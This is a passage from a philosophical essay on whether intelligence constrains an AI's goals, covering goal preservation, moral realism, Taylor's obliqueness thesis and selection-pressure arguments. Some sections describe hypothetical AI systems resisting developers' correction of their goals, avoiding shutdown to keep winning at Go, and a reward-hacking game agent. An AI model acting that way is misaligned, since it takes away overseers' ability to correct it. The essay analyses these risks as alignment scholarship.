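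In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, another page on their site, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the pill with an old joke. A man says he is glad he doesn't like spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he can't stand the stuff. The joke works because his only objection to spinach is the taste, which wouldn't bother him if he liked it. The pill would remove Gandhi's horror of killing, but his victims would still be dead. Gandhi has a reason to refuse it because he cares about those people, not just about how he will feel.

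Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when a machine would reason as Gandhi does. They imagine a program that plays chess by typing its moves. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its goal with a rule giving full marks whatever happens. Suppose it now gets one point for each win and expects to win 60 of its next 100 games. With the new rule it would have no reason to play well, so suppose it would lose them all. What it does depends on how it scores the future:

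| How the program scores the next 100 games | Keeps its goal | Replaces its goal |
|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, foreseeing how it would play | 60 | 0 |
| By whatever goal it would have by then | 60 | 100 |
| By its present goal, assuming that it would play as before | 60 | 60 |

A program that foresees the effect of a command to change its goal, and scores the future by its present goal, will leave the goal alone. One that scores the future by its future goal will type the command at once. One that ignores how the command would affect its play has no preference about typing it, so it might do so by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that the power to rewrite itself is harmless for the first kind of program but not for the other two. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already concluded that an agent would not choose to change its utility function, but Everitt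 and colleagues point out that it showed only that at least one of the agent's best policies leaves the function alone. They prove that, for the first kind of agent, essentially all of the best policies do.

So whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it makes decisions, and intelligence alone does not guarantee that it will. An agent that does would protect good and bad goals alike, so it might resist developers trying to correct a slightly wrong goal as much as thieves trying to corrupt a good one. Bostrom suggests that a software agent may prioritize keeping its goal over surviving, since a copy could take over its work only if the copy had the same goal.

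Bostrom lists several reasons why even an agent that reasons like Gandhi might still change its goals. It might adopt keeping promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it in a bargain. Other agents might reward it for having different goals. It might already want to become more compassionate. Or some part of its goal might take up so much memory, and matter so rarely, that it would do better to delete that part.

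The LessWrong contributor erratio asks whether Gandhi should take the pill if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous AI. He might take it if he wants as few people as possible to die and expects to kill fewer people than the AI would, but he should refuse if he wants never to kill anyone himself.

People also change their goals knowingly. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. They may already want to be a parent, or to be someone who loves in that way, in which case the new goal serves an old one. People also let their goals drift without choosing to, and Bostrom thinks this may often happen because they don't know exactly what their goals are.

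## Whether reason alone would change an agent's goals

An agent might also give up a goal because it discovers that the goal is wrong. Many people expect this of a very intelligent machine. If it understood everything, they think, it would understand that turning people into paperclips is bad, and it would stop. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
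2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would find them.
3. Whoever grasps them will want to act on them, strongly enough to override other motives.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combination of three claims: that moral truths exist, that intelligence leads an agent to them, and that the agent will then act on them. A machine whose only goal is making paperclips would have no moral truths to discover if none exist. If some exist but intelligence does not lead to them, the machine may never learn that killing is wrong. If it learns this but doesn't care, it will go on making paperclips.

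In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards moral realism, the first premise, and about 41% leaned towards internalism, which is close to the third. If the same people answered both questions, between 7% and 41% of them hold both views. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the share is probably below the 27% we would expect if the two views were unrelated.

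### Parfit's man and the first premise

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man who does not care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The case is a good test of whether a desire can be irrational in itself, because the man has no false beliefs. He knows that an operation will hurt more on Tuesday, that he is the one who will suffer, and that "Tuesday" is only a name in a calendar. *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) calls his preference for Tuesday irrational because it discriminates arbitrarily between days. If that is right, at least one truth about what people should want does not depend on what they do want.

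Parfit later built an argument on agony, which Sobel (2011) sets out in two steps in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*. The first is that we have reasons now to avoid future agony. The second is that subjectivism, the view that all our reasons come from our desires, cannot explain this and so is false. According to Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter?*, Parfit thought we could see that we have such reasons just as we see that 1 + 1 = 2. Sobel accepts the first step, so the dispute is over the second. A subjectivist could count the desires the man will have on Tuesday, when he will badly want the pain to stop. Michael Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, also thinks that Parfit's arguments against subjectivism fail.

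A common objection to the idea that moral truths exist is that careful thinkers disagree about right and wrong. Mathematicians also disagree about which unproved conjectures are true, but they mostly agree on what would count as a proof, while philosophers don't agree on what would settle a moral question. This makes the first premise less certain but doesn't refute it.

One essayist who argues from moral realism against the orthogonality thesis puts the chance that realism is true at 85%. He then adds half of the remaining 15%, on the grounds that nothing matters if realism is false, to get 92.5%. But this is at most a reason to *act* as if realism were true, and it doesn't make moral truths more likely to exist or a machine more likely to find them.

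The philosopher Sharon Street has defended the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one of her readings of the case, in which he starts to care about Tuesday's pain at midnight and regrets what he arranged. His earlier and later selves then conflict. Suppose on Monday he books an agonising operation for Tuesday to avoid a mild one on Wednesday. If he is clever, he will foresee that he'll try to cancel, and will tell the surgeon to ignore his calls. His intelligence helps him enforce the odd preference but doesn't remove it.

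Parfit (2001) distinguishes the reasons we have, which depend on the facts, from whether we are rational, which depends on our beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire may be rational to jump into the canal, though he has no reason to. Parfit thinks the two coincide for someone who knows the facts. The Tuesday man knows all the facts, so he is irrational by this standard, although, as Bostrom pointed out, he may still plan very well. The essayist reasons that a fully rational man would drop his indifference to Tuesdays, and that a machine millions of times cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann would likewise drop its goal of making paperclips. But the essayist has not shown that being cleverer makes an agent rational in Parfit's sense.

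### Whether intelligence finds moral truths

The essayist's best argument for the second premise is that reasoning is general. Evolution shaped people to have offspring, yet they also worked out calculus and questioned their own instincts. A machine able to take over the world would need calculus too, and would know that no bachelor is married. Nobody learns such facts by observation, so he asks why a machine that can discover them could not also discover moral facts.

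Experience corrects mistakes in engineering more reliably than mistakes in ethics. A paperclip-making machine will make fewer paperclips if it miscalculates the strength of steel wire, but it may make just as many if it wrongly thinks cruelty is permissible. To deal with people, it has to know what they believe about cruelty, but not whether they are right. It might still find the truth by thinking, as mathematicians have found many truths they had no use for.

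A critic who is himself a moral realist raised another difficulty. He compared possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres. Reasoning removes contradictions and so moves a thinker towards a centre, but nothing marks which centre is the true one. Somebody who starts from "pain is bad" and somebody who starts from "only paperclips matter" could both become perfectly consistent and never agree. The essayist answered that reasoning also lets us grasp new truths. It may, but when two people reason their way to the same moral view, it is hard to tell whether they found a truth or began from similar feelings.

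Moral truths might also be bad for humanity. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on it would turn all the matter it could reach into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains fall far short of that maximum, so the machine would convert them too. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine keeps the Milky Way for us and converts the other galaxies.

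### Whether knowing is enough to care

Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. This would explain why, if a woman says she ought to visit her father but feels no motivation to go, we may wonder whether she means it. Opponents of internalism point to *amoralists*, such as a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives his friends wise advice, but does not care at all about doing what is right. Some psychopaths may be like this.

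Dung argues that internalism would not protect us even if it were true. Internalists agree that the professor could exist, but deny that he is making real moral judgements, since he uses words like "wrong" without fully meaning them. A machine could therefore say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and internalism would imply only that it had not been sincere.

This exposes a problem with the word "grasp" in the convergence argument. If grasping a moral truth includes caring about it, the third premise is true by definition, but intelligence alone may not be enough for grasping. If grasping only means getting the right answers, intelligence may well be enough, but the professor shows that someone can have those answers without being moved by them. The argument works only if intelligence by itself brings a kind of insight that also motivates. Many internalists claim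 only that moral judgements move people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and they accept that other motives can outweigh these judgements.

Yudkowsky goes further in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* and denies that any argument could persuade every possible mind. He imagines a mind with a transistor that outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts a certain argument. Somebody could build a nearly identical mind in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor at that moment and sets the transistor to −3 volts. The second mind would not accept the argument, however good it was, because whether a mind accepts an argument depends on how the mind works.

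He also applies this to beliefs about the world. Suppose somebody draws four red balls and one white one from a barrel. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary ball of each colour, so the chance that the next ball is red is (4 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 5/7. Another mind could begin with different assumptions, follow the laws of probability just as strictly, and arrive at 2/7. The barrel has definite contents even though no evidence about them would persuade every possible mind. So even if some minds reject every moral argument, there could still be moral truths.

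The second mind will also usually lose its bets about barrels, which matters because someone who believes in moral convergence can ignore incompetent minds and claim only that the capable ones agree. The grey man is a problem for this claim if we can put him where he doesn't damage a mind's abilities. The obvious place is between its moral conclusions and its choices, where he would seem to leave its predictions and plans intact. Even *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay that attacks the orthogonality thesis on other grounds, grants that pure reason cannot compel a mind that starts with no assumptions.

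The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that the grey man might do damage even there. He cites research on psychopaths and proposes that people learn to respond to moral and non-moral features of a situation together, so one could not easily remove the first ability from a highly intelligent machine without harming the second. He does not claim that every superintelligence would have to be moral. Dung replies that this concerns moral *understanding*, while the orthogonality thesis concerns goals. That is a good reply if responding to someone's pain only means noticing that it matters morally. If it includes caring about the pain, Railton's suggestion does concern goals, and we would have to find out whether it is right by studying how minds learn.

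Dung says that refuting the thesis requires showing that a mind can't acquire certain abilities without certain goals. He thinks existing machines suggest that it can. For example, some game-playing programs have become skilled at collecting points by moving endlessly in circles, which achieves nothing useful. He leaves open whether developers could train a machine with broad, real-world abilities using an arbitrary reward.

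### Müller and Cannon's charge

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon find a shift of meaning on the other side of the debate. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, put the usual argument for danger like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

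They think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. The first is about *general* intelligence, which exceeds ours in almost every kind of thinking. The second is about *instrumental* intelligence, or skill in reaching whatever goals one already has. They compare the two to a general and a foot soldier. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war. If a machine can think as broadly as people do, it can reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do. If it can't, it is hard to see how it would escape our control. A chess program, for example, can beat every human at chess but can't reason about anything else.

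Müller and Cannon use the example of a much improved version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect such a machine to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but apparently not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon ask why it would reach the first thought but not the second.

Häggström answers that the machine could consider both thoughts, but considering a thought is different from accepting it. A more intelligent mind will accept fewer false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. He takes another sentence from their list, that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If this means the machine would win fewer games, it is false. If it means more people would break the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree and not care. Accepting the sentence would stop the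 machine only if it stated an objective moral truth that motivates every intelligent mind, which is the Tall Order again.

Cannon invited criticism of the paper in an online discussion, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* One moral realist there said that a machine might well work out that making paperclips is wrong and behave as before. Another participant imagined a man surrounded by simulated people who feel nothing. He knows that everyone he loves is in prison and will be tortured forever unless he wins a game of Go. He would bribe his opponent and guard his own life, much as the machine would, although he is able to think about ethics. So a mind can pursue one goal ruthlessly and still be capable of reflection.

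But people do revise their goals, so one might expect a machine to do the same. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which nobody revises. A father's love for his daughter would then be only a means to something like food, which is hard to believe if he would go hungry for her. Dung's better suggestion is that training may fix a machine's goals by a process separate from its reasoning, even if nothing similar is true of people.

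The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maker could not see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that if it switched for that reason, paperclips had never been its final goal. He has since admitted that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of that kind, which the Tall Order would rule out. He does allow for one kind of switch, in which the paperclip maker changes its goal for the sake of paperclips. For example, a stronger machine could threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the paperclip maker took up ecosystem preservation, and promise it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did.

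Reflection could also change a mind's goals without leading it to moral truth. Armstrong suggested to Häggström picturing the goals as changing over time until they settle. There might be a few stable sets of goals they could settle on, whereas the orthogonality thesis would allow almost any set and the Tall Order only one. In the online discussion, someone gave the example of an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both grow wiser but never change sides.

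Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence, which is what Bostrom meant, so their charge does not count against the thesis itself. It does count against the assumption that a machine could think broadly enough to outwit humanity but not broadly enough to think about its own goals. The argument for danger doesn't need that assumption. We can use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout and add that the machine can reflect on its goals. The second premise then implies that it might reflect on a terrible goal and keep it. Whether that is possible depends on whether knowing what is right is enough to make a mind care about it. The argument also doesn't need the claim that the machine *would* be out of control, because a risk requires only that it might be. Müller and Cannon came close to conceding this in the discussion.

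### Using truth and cooperation, or valuing them

According to several recent arguments for convergence, any superintelligence would need certain things that people also value. These arguments do not rely on objective morality. We can test them as we tested the man's car keys, by asking whether the superintelligence would still want these things if they were no longer useful to it.

A May 2026 essay, *ASI motives and the ontonormative goods (re IABIED’s core argument)*, replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED). It argues that every artificial superintelligence (ASI) would value the true, the beautiful and the good. An ASI would value truth because false beliefs would ruin its plans, and beauty because elegant ideas tend to be simpler and to apply more widely. And since it has to keep itself going, some things would be good for it and others bad,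 so it would form a concept of the good and be guided by it.

The arguments about truth and beauty show only that the machine would use them as means to its goals. A paperclip maker would want to know where to find iron ore, but it wouldn't give up one paperclip to learn the exact number of grains of sand on Boracay unless the number was useful. Wanting true beliefs also doesn't make a machine honest, since a swindler needs to know where the money is and to keep his victim from knowing. According to the essay, the good would be more than a means, because concern for its own continuation would shape everything the machine thought. But a machine can care about keeping its battery full without caring about us. When a reader asked how these values differed from instrumentally convergent goals, the author agreed that the argument could be stated in those terms, and said that it doesn't address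 how the machine would treat people.

Another writer argues that morality emerges in any agent that pursues a goal. A machine that wants paperclips will rank everything by how much it helps to make them. It will also have to decide whether the chance of tripling production justifies a plan that is equally likely to end it forever. The writer calls this moral reasoning, but a burglar choosing which window to break reasons the same way. The writer accepts that the final goal can remain arbitrary, so the argument gives no reason to expect the machine to value truth or cooperation for its own sake.

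The same writer hopes that a machine with thousands of goals would be slow to do anything drastic. If each extra goal doubled the work of finding the best plan, 1,000 goals would take about 10³⁰¹ operations. But the work need not double. If a plan's value is the sum of its scores on each goal, comparing a million plans on 1,000 goals takes a billion scores, which an ordinary computer could calculate quickly.

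*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* makes a similar claim for cooperation, which it says complex systems tend to settle into. Suppose two machines that care only about paperclips trade with each other repeatedly. Each gains 3 paperclips from a round in which both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. Once either has cheated, both cheat from then on. If the chance of another round is always *p*, the expected totals are

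honesty: 3 / (1 − *p*)

cheating: 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*)

Honesty earns more paperclips than cheating when *p* is above one half. At 0.9, honesty earns 30 and cheating earns 14, while at 0.2, honesty earns 3.75 and cheating earns 5.25. The machines' goal is the same in both cases, but they stop being honest when they expect the interaction to end soon. They would also stop if the other side became too weak to punish cheating, as people might be when dealing with a superintelligence. According to the essay itself, the orthogonality thesis remains a logical possibility.

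Reasoning has more effect on what an agent pursues when its goal names something it still has to investigate. *A testable approach to AI value alignment* gives the example of a machine told to maximise humanity's long-term economic productivity. It might at first favour slavery, then learn more about what "productivity for humanity" involves and conclude that people need their freedom. Its goal would stay the same, much as Petersen's Scrooge always wanted happiness but was wrong about what would bring it. But what the machine ends up pursuing depends on the wording of its goal. A machine told to make paperclips has much less to learn about what its goal means. And if "productivity" turned out to mean output alone, further investigation would rule out slavery only if slavery reduced output.

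## Whether the way minds are built and selected limits their goals

A strange goal might also disappear without the mind learning that the goal is wrong. Learning might change the concepts that define the goal, the goal might stop the mind from thinking efficiently, or the mind might lose to rivals with more useful goals. People who make these arguments mostly accept that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible. They deny that goals and intelligence would be uncorrelated in the minds we will actually get. They also reject the strong thesis on Arbital, that a strange goal brings no handicap of its own.

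### Goals stated in concepts that change

Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) sorts the parts of a mind by what happens to them as it becomes more intelligent. An *orthogonal* part doesn't change. A *diagonal* part converges on the same answer in every mind, as chemists' beliefs about water have done. Taylor thinks that minds also have *oblique* parts, which change as intelligence grows but don't end up the same in every mind. She thinks we can't separate these parts into a belief and a value, so a mind doesn't divide neatly into diagonal beliefs and orthogonal values.

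One of her arguments concerns ontology, meaning an agent's theory of what exists. An agent has to define its goal in terms of some ontology, and a more intelligent agent tends to adopt a more accurate one. Suppose a family builds a robot to keep ghosts out of their house. The robot believes, as they do, that every cold draught at night is a ghost and that ghosts are what frighten people. Its utility is minus the number of ghosts in the house. Then it studies physics and concludes that there are no ghosts. It has three plans for the night:

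| Plan | Ghosts | Draughts | Frightened people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Seal the windows | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Leave a lamp on | 0 | 3 | 1 |

If the robot takes its goal literally, all three plans score 0 and it has no reason to do anything. If it decides that "ghosts" were really draughts, it seals the windows. If it decides that they were whatever frightened the family, it leaves a lamp on. It never had to distinguish these goals while it believed in ghosts, so its old utility function doesn't determine which it should pursue now.

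Researchers have tried to keep using the old function by translating each state of the world, as the new theory describes it, into a state the old theory could describe, preserving as much structure as possible. They then apply the old function to the result. Taylor finds the known solutions unsatisfying, including those in a paper on "ontological crises" from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI alignment. The translation is hard for the robot because draughts resemble the old ghosts in when they come and how they get in, while fear resembles them in its effect on the family, and the robot cannot learn from physics which resemblance matters more.

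Taylor says that paperclips, too, matter most to minds of about human intelligence and become less natural as a category for cleverer ones. This is less convincing, because paperclips do exist. A physicist who knows that her keys are mostly empty space can still find them. But a more capable machine does have to define "paperclip" more exactly. If the smallest paperclip weighs a gram, a tonne of steel makes a million of them. If one weighing a millionth of a gram also counts, the same steel makes a trillion, and a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible will make only that size.

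This also affects the argument that a machine could pursue paperclips as skilfully as people would pursue them for pay. In Arbital's version, an alien offers a million dollars' worth of wealth for each paperclip. Taylor largely accepts the argument, but adds that cleverer people would form different beliefs about what the alien would reward, and so make different plans.

Taylor thinks that reflection can change values even when they don't refer to anything imaginary. For example, a man might want to keep the particular atoms in his body, then realise that swapping a carbon atom for an identical one would change nothing he could point to, and stop caring about keeping them. One could say that he only ever wanted to survive and has learned what survival involves, but Taylor finds it hard to see how such changes could all come from applying new information to a fixed set of values.

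Taylor's mathematical model for this is *logical induction*, a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets it can. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, and different versions of the procedure may assign different probabilities to them forever. But the probabilities still have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a machine gives one such statement a probability of 0.6 and another 0.7, then proves that they can't both be true. Their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so it has to lower at least one of them, but it could settle on 0.4 and 0.6 or on 0.5 and 0.5. The probabilities are oblique in her sense, because reasoning changes them without fully determining their final values.

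If machines worked out their goals in this way, their goals would be oblique too. But a designer might keep the goal in a separate part that reasoning never changes, like the destination in a route-finder. Taylor answers that simple designs of this kind tend to fail when given enough computing power, because a large search through possible programs may find one that has its own aims and may take over. Most of her examples are theoretical problems that alignment researchers have found in proposed designs, so it is hard to say how often this would happen in practice.

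Some of her other arguments are weaker. She notes that different combinations of beliefs and wants can produce the same choice, as with the brother and sister who both took umbrellas. She infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, it probably changes values too. But beliefs and wants could still be separate in each sibling's head, even if an observer can't tell the brother's forecast from his sister's dislike of rain. She also argues that only very intelligent agents can come close to consistent preferences. If so, intelligence affects how well an agent's preferences fit together, but the agent could still want paperclips.

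There is also a practical reason to expect goals and abilities to be mixed together. *Orthogonality is Expensive* summarises an argument by Millidge that systems often learn what to do directly from their reward because this takes fewer resources than keeping a general model of the world and searching it. For example, if the van that drove between five places only ever goes to the hospital, its program can memorise one instruction for each of the other four places, such as "at the bridge, head for the market". To get from anywhere to anywhere, it would need 20 instructions. With 1,000 places, the numbers are 999 and 999,000. The specialised program needs far fewer instructions, but it can't be used to get to other destinations, such as the dump.

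That explains why developers can't simply give a trained system a new goal. But they could have trained a program to drive to the dump with just four instructions, so the saving does not favour sensible destinations. One commenter on the summary suggested that a system might have to give up some of its original goals to become more intelligent. Another thought that even a slight shift could be disastrous if only a very narrow range of goals is compatible with human life.

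Bostrom allowed that some goals do not fit into an overly simple model of the world, and *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* makes the same point. But this doesn't stop a clever machine from having a simple goal.

Taylor's case is strongest for goals that depend on a mistaken or unfinished idea, as many human goals may. She guesses that values are only 3 degrees away from being diagonal, but says it is unclear what this number measures. Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, replied that alignment matters as much as ever if superintelligent machines could end up with different values, only some of which would be acceptable to us. He added that Yudkowsky had recognised similar complications early on. If values shift with learning, developers have to consider a machine's future values as well as its current ones.

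### Whether one goal leaves too many options

Heylighen thinks a mind that kept its values separate from its intelligence could not cope with the number of things it might do. He illustrates this with a simplified count of chess games. If a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer written with a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms.

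He calls this the *frame problem*. An agent in a complicated world can't examine everything that might matter, so something has to direct it to what is relevant. In animals, he says, values direct attention through what Campbell called vicarious selectors. A thirsty animal notices the sound of water and ignores most pebbles. He thinks language models avoid the problem by learning from human writing which words would plausibly come next, and that they absorb human values in the process.

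He concludes that forcing a machine to judge everything by one rigid utility function would bring the problem back. Suppose a machine tries to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. It replaces the wooden parts of its factory with metal because of termites, then has to deal with rust. If it replaces the metal with concrete, the concrete may decay, and so on without end.

The chess count shows that nobody can examine every possible game, but it doesn't show that a player with one goal must play badly. AlphaZero used only the results of games to learn which pieces matter most. Heylighen himself says that more computing power greatly improves play. A sense of relevance also greatly reduces the search. Suppose a program looks eight turns ahead, with 30 possible moves at each turn. It has to examine about 656 billion sequences if it considers every move, but only 6,561 if it has learned to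 consider just the three most promising.

Which moves are promising depends on the goal. If we trained a chess program to lose, it would learn to look for ways to give its queen away, and could ignore most other moves. So a program needs a way to tell what is relevant to its goal, but the goal doesn't have to be sensible.

Heylighen could reply that chess is a closed world with clear results. Rules of thumb learned there don't transfer easily to other problems, and in the open world an agent needs some way to tell whether each step is taking it in the right direction. This is a real difficulty for distant goals. The agent in Burda and colleagues' maze, for example, found its distant reward only when it was also curious. But a machine could have curiosity as an additional drive, or learn from people what usually matters when running a factory. A human manufacturer insures her building against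 fire and deals with termites if they come, without listing every obstacle to making paperclips. A machine could work in the same way, and make a great many paperclips without a perfect plan.

Heylighen also argues that a mind with many competing values is more flexible. When an animal hears a twig crack, fear may take over and make it flee. But a machine that wanted only paperclips would also have a reason to flee a fire, since it could not make more paperclips if the fire destroyed it.

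He claims that language models learn people's values along with their knowledge. He says there is no chance that such a model would propose feeding people into a paperclip factory, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. But he also says that developers must train models to refuse requests for bomb instructions and blackmail letters. That training would be unnecessary if knowing chemistry or how to write a persuasive letter always came with a concern for other people. By his own account, these models take their goals from their users, who want to use the same knowledge for very different purposes.

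### Competition and the value of intelligence

A mind that needs curiosity and planning to reach some other goal might come to want them for their own sake, as Mill's miser came to want money. The philosopher Nick Land expects something like this of advanced intelligence in general. *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes his essay "Against Orthogonality", in which he rejects the idea that values stand outside intelligence. Land points out that even defenders of orthogonality accept that advanced minds would share what the AI researcher Steve Omohundro calls "basic AI drives". They regard these drives as instrumental convergence, but Land thinks they are what intelligence is really for.

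*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, published in April 2026, develops Land's view into an argument about competition:

1. A capable mind understands its goal through concepts it has learned, so it has to preserve the goal as those concepts change.
2. Preserving a narrow goal such as making paperclips uses resources that a mind which values intelligence for itself can spend on growing.
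3. When minds compete and improve themselves, these costs affect which of them survive.
4. Intelligence is useful in almost any environment, whereas claws or shells are useful only in some.
5. So competition favours minds that want intelligence for its own sake.

According to the essay, an intelligence whose goal is to make paperclips would have to keep translating between its best theory of physics and the everyday idea of a bent wire. It would also have to reject changes that made its motives more adaptive, and defend itself against rivals that pursue power more directly.

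How much this matters depends on whether preserving a goal takes more resources as the machine grows. Suppose two machines double their resources every round, but the paperclip maker uses 1% of its resources before each doubling to preserve its goal. After 100 rounds it has 37% as much as its rival, and after 1,000 rounds about 1/23,000 as much. Now suppose both start with 100 units and the paperclip maker uses only 1 unit before each doubling, however large it becomes. It then never falls below 98% of its rival's resources. The amount needed might grow if every part of the machine had to understand paperclips, but it might stay small if one part kept the definition and the rest followed instructions. The essay does not establish which is more likely.

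A machine that values intelligence would have a similar problem. "Intelligence" is at least as vague as "paperclip", so the machine would have to decide what counts as more intelligence whenever its concepts changed.

The main reply to the argument is that a paperclip maker can pursue intelligence as a means to making paperclips. If it foresaw a long contest, it might put all its resources into becoming more capable and make no paperclips until it had won. It would behave like a rival that wanted intelligence for its own sake, so competition could not favour one over the other. The essay accepts that a machine can seek intelligence without valuing it for its own sake, but argues that we still have to ask which motives would survive reflection and unexpected changes.

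Valuing intelligence for its own sake could also be a handicap. Suppose a machine has 10 hours a day to divide between thinking and building, and its output is the hours of thinking multiplied by the hours of building. A machine that values thinking only as a means would spend 5 hours on each, which gives the highest possible output, 25. A machine that values thinking for its own sake so much that it thinks for 8 hours would produce only 16.

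The essay's evidence that means become ends in themselves comes mainly from humans. Our ancestors' curiosity and desire for status helped them survive and reproduce, and their descendants built the Large Hadron Collider. But the essay also mentions monasteries, birth control, and people who ruin their lives over chess. These examples show that humans have come to want many different things, which fits Taylor's view better than Land's.

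Natural selection gave animals rewards for useful means partly because animals could not plan for distant ends. A machine that can already plan has less need for such rewards, but one that is still learning may need them, as an infant does, and may keep them after it learns to plan. So machines may be more likely to start valuing means as ends during early training than in a later contest between superintelligent machines. The means they came to value this way would depend on what the training rewarded.

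The essay also calls it contradictory to suppose that a mind could be reflective enough to defeat everyone else but never notice that its goal was an accident of training. But such a mind could notice this and not care. A father who learns that natural selection gave him his love for his daughter does not usually stop loving her. A machine's love of intelligence would also have come from selection, so if that origin were a reason to give up a goal, it would be a reason to give up this one too.

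Another reply is that a machine with a narrow goal might win before competition could eliminate it. If the paperclip maker that loses 1% a round starts with twice its rival's resources, it stays ahead for 68 rounds. If it disables its rival during that time, the handicap no longer matters. The essay calls this the strongest objection, and answers that the winner would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for new threats. But the winner could use its intelligence to do all this and still want only paperclips.

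Simple replicators are a problem for the argument too. One commenter pointed out that ants are very successful because they suit their environments, and suggested that vast numbers of small, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few very clever ones. Suppose a simple program doubles its numbers every day and a clever one every ten days. After 30 days, one simple program has become about a billion, and one clever program has become eight. Each clever program would have to be worth more than 130 million simple ones. Someone replied that ants are not competing with us to rule the universe, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. That may be true of ants, but we can't assume it of programs that copy useful tricks from their competitors.

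*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists findings that would count against it:

- Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets even when their concepts change greatly.
- Systems that modify themselves protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards keeping more options open.
- Agents that seek intelligence regularly lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments.
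- Reflection does not usually unsettle narrow goals in people or AI systems.
- A single winner fixes a narrow goal in place before selection can act.

The last would make the essay's view much less comforting, even if that view were right about the long run. The first is hard to test, because a model may never have adopted its training target as its own goal, so behaviour that later departs from the target need not mean that intelligence changed its goal. A machine that switched from making paperclips to making staples after reflection would have changed its goal without moving towards Land's.

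A better test would show whether a machine values intelligence as an end or only as a means. We could offer it an insight that would never affect anything it did, on the condition that it give up one paperclip. A machine that valued intelligence for its own sake might accept, while one that valued only paperclips would refuse.

Even if the selection argument is right, it doesn't show that every general intelligence must have one fundamental value. Under that argument, a single value is only the likely result of long competition, and a brilliant paperclip maker could still exist. Machines under other pressures might develop differently. Heylighen notes that people select AI systems for usefulness, which may favour a wish to please more than a love of thinking. Machines that all wanted more intelligence might also want to think about different things, such as number theory or the weather.

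## Whether every agent must have some particular value, or any

Competition could make some goals common but not compulsory. Philosophers called constitutivists think the nature of action can make a goal compulsory. They hold that acting involves a certain aim, so anything without this aim does not really act.

Constitutivists usually compare action to chess. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, points out that someone who moves the pieces legally but doesn't try to reach checkmate isn't really playing. A player may also want to prolong the game or teach her opponent a trick, but she must still aim at checkmate. If action had an aim like this, every agent would share it, whatever else it wanted. Constitutivists usually add that having an aim gives one a reason to pursue it, so they hope to find reasons that apply to everyone. The difficulty is finding an aim common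 to actions as different as brushing one's teeth, robbing a shop and listening to a concert.

### Making sense to oneself

The philosopher David Velleman's candidate is self-understanding. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing without having to watch herself.
2. The best explanation is that she wants to know what she is doing, so she forms an expectation about what she will do and then acts to fulfil it.
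3. So every action comes partly from a desire to know what one is doing, and would not be an action without it.

Katsafanas imagines wanting a cup of coffee. If he poured the pot down the sink instead, he would not understand what he was doing, so his desire to understand himself gives him a reason to fill a cup. Of all the views in the philosophy of action, this view is the closest to a preference for the familiar, because the agent makes its behaviour predictable by doing what it expects to do. But the desire concerns only the agent's own actions. It gives nobody a reason to move into an empty closet, and a woman who did so for no reason would be baffled by her own behaviour.

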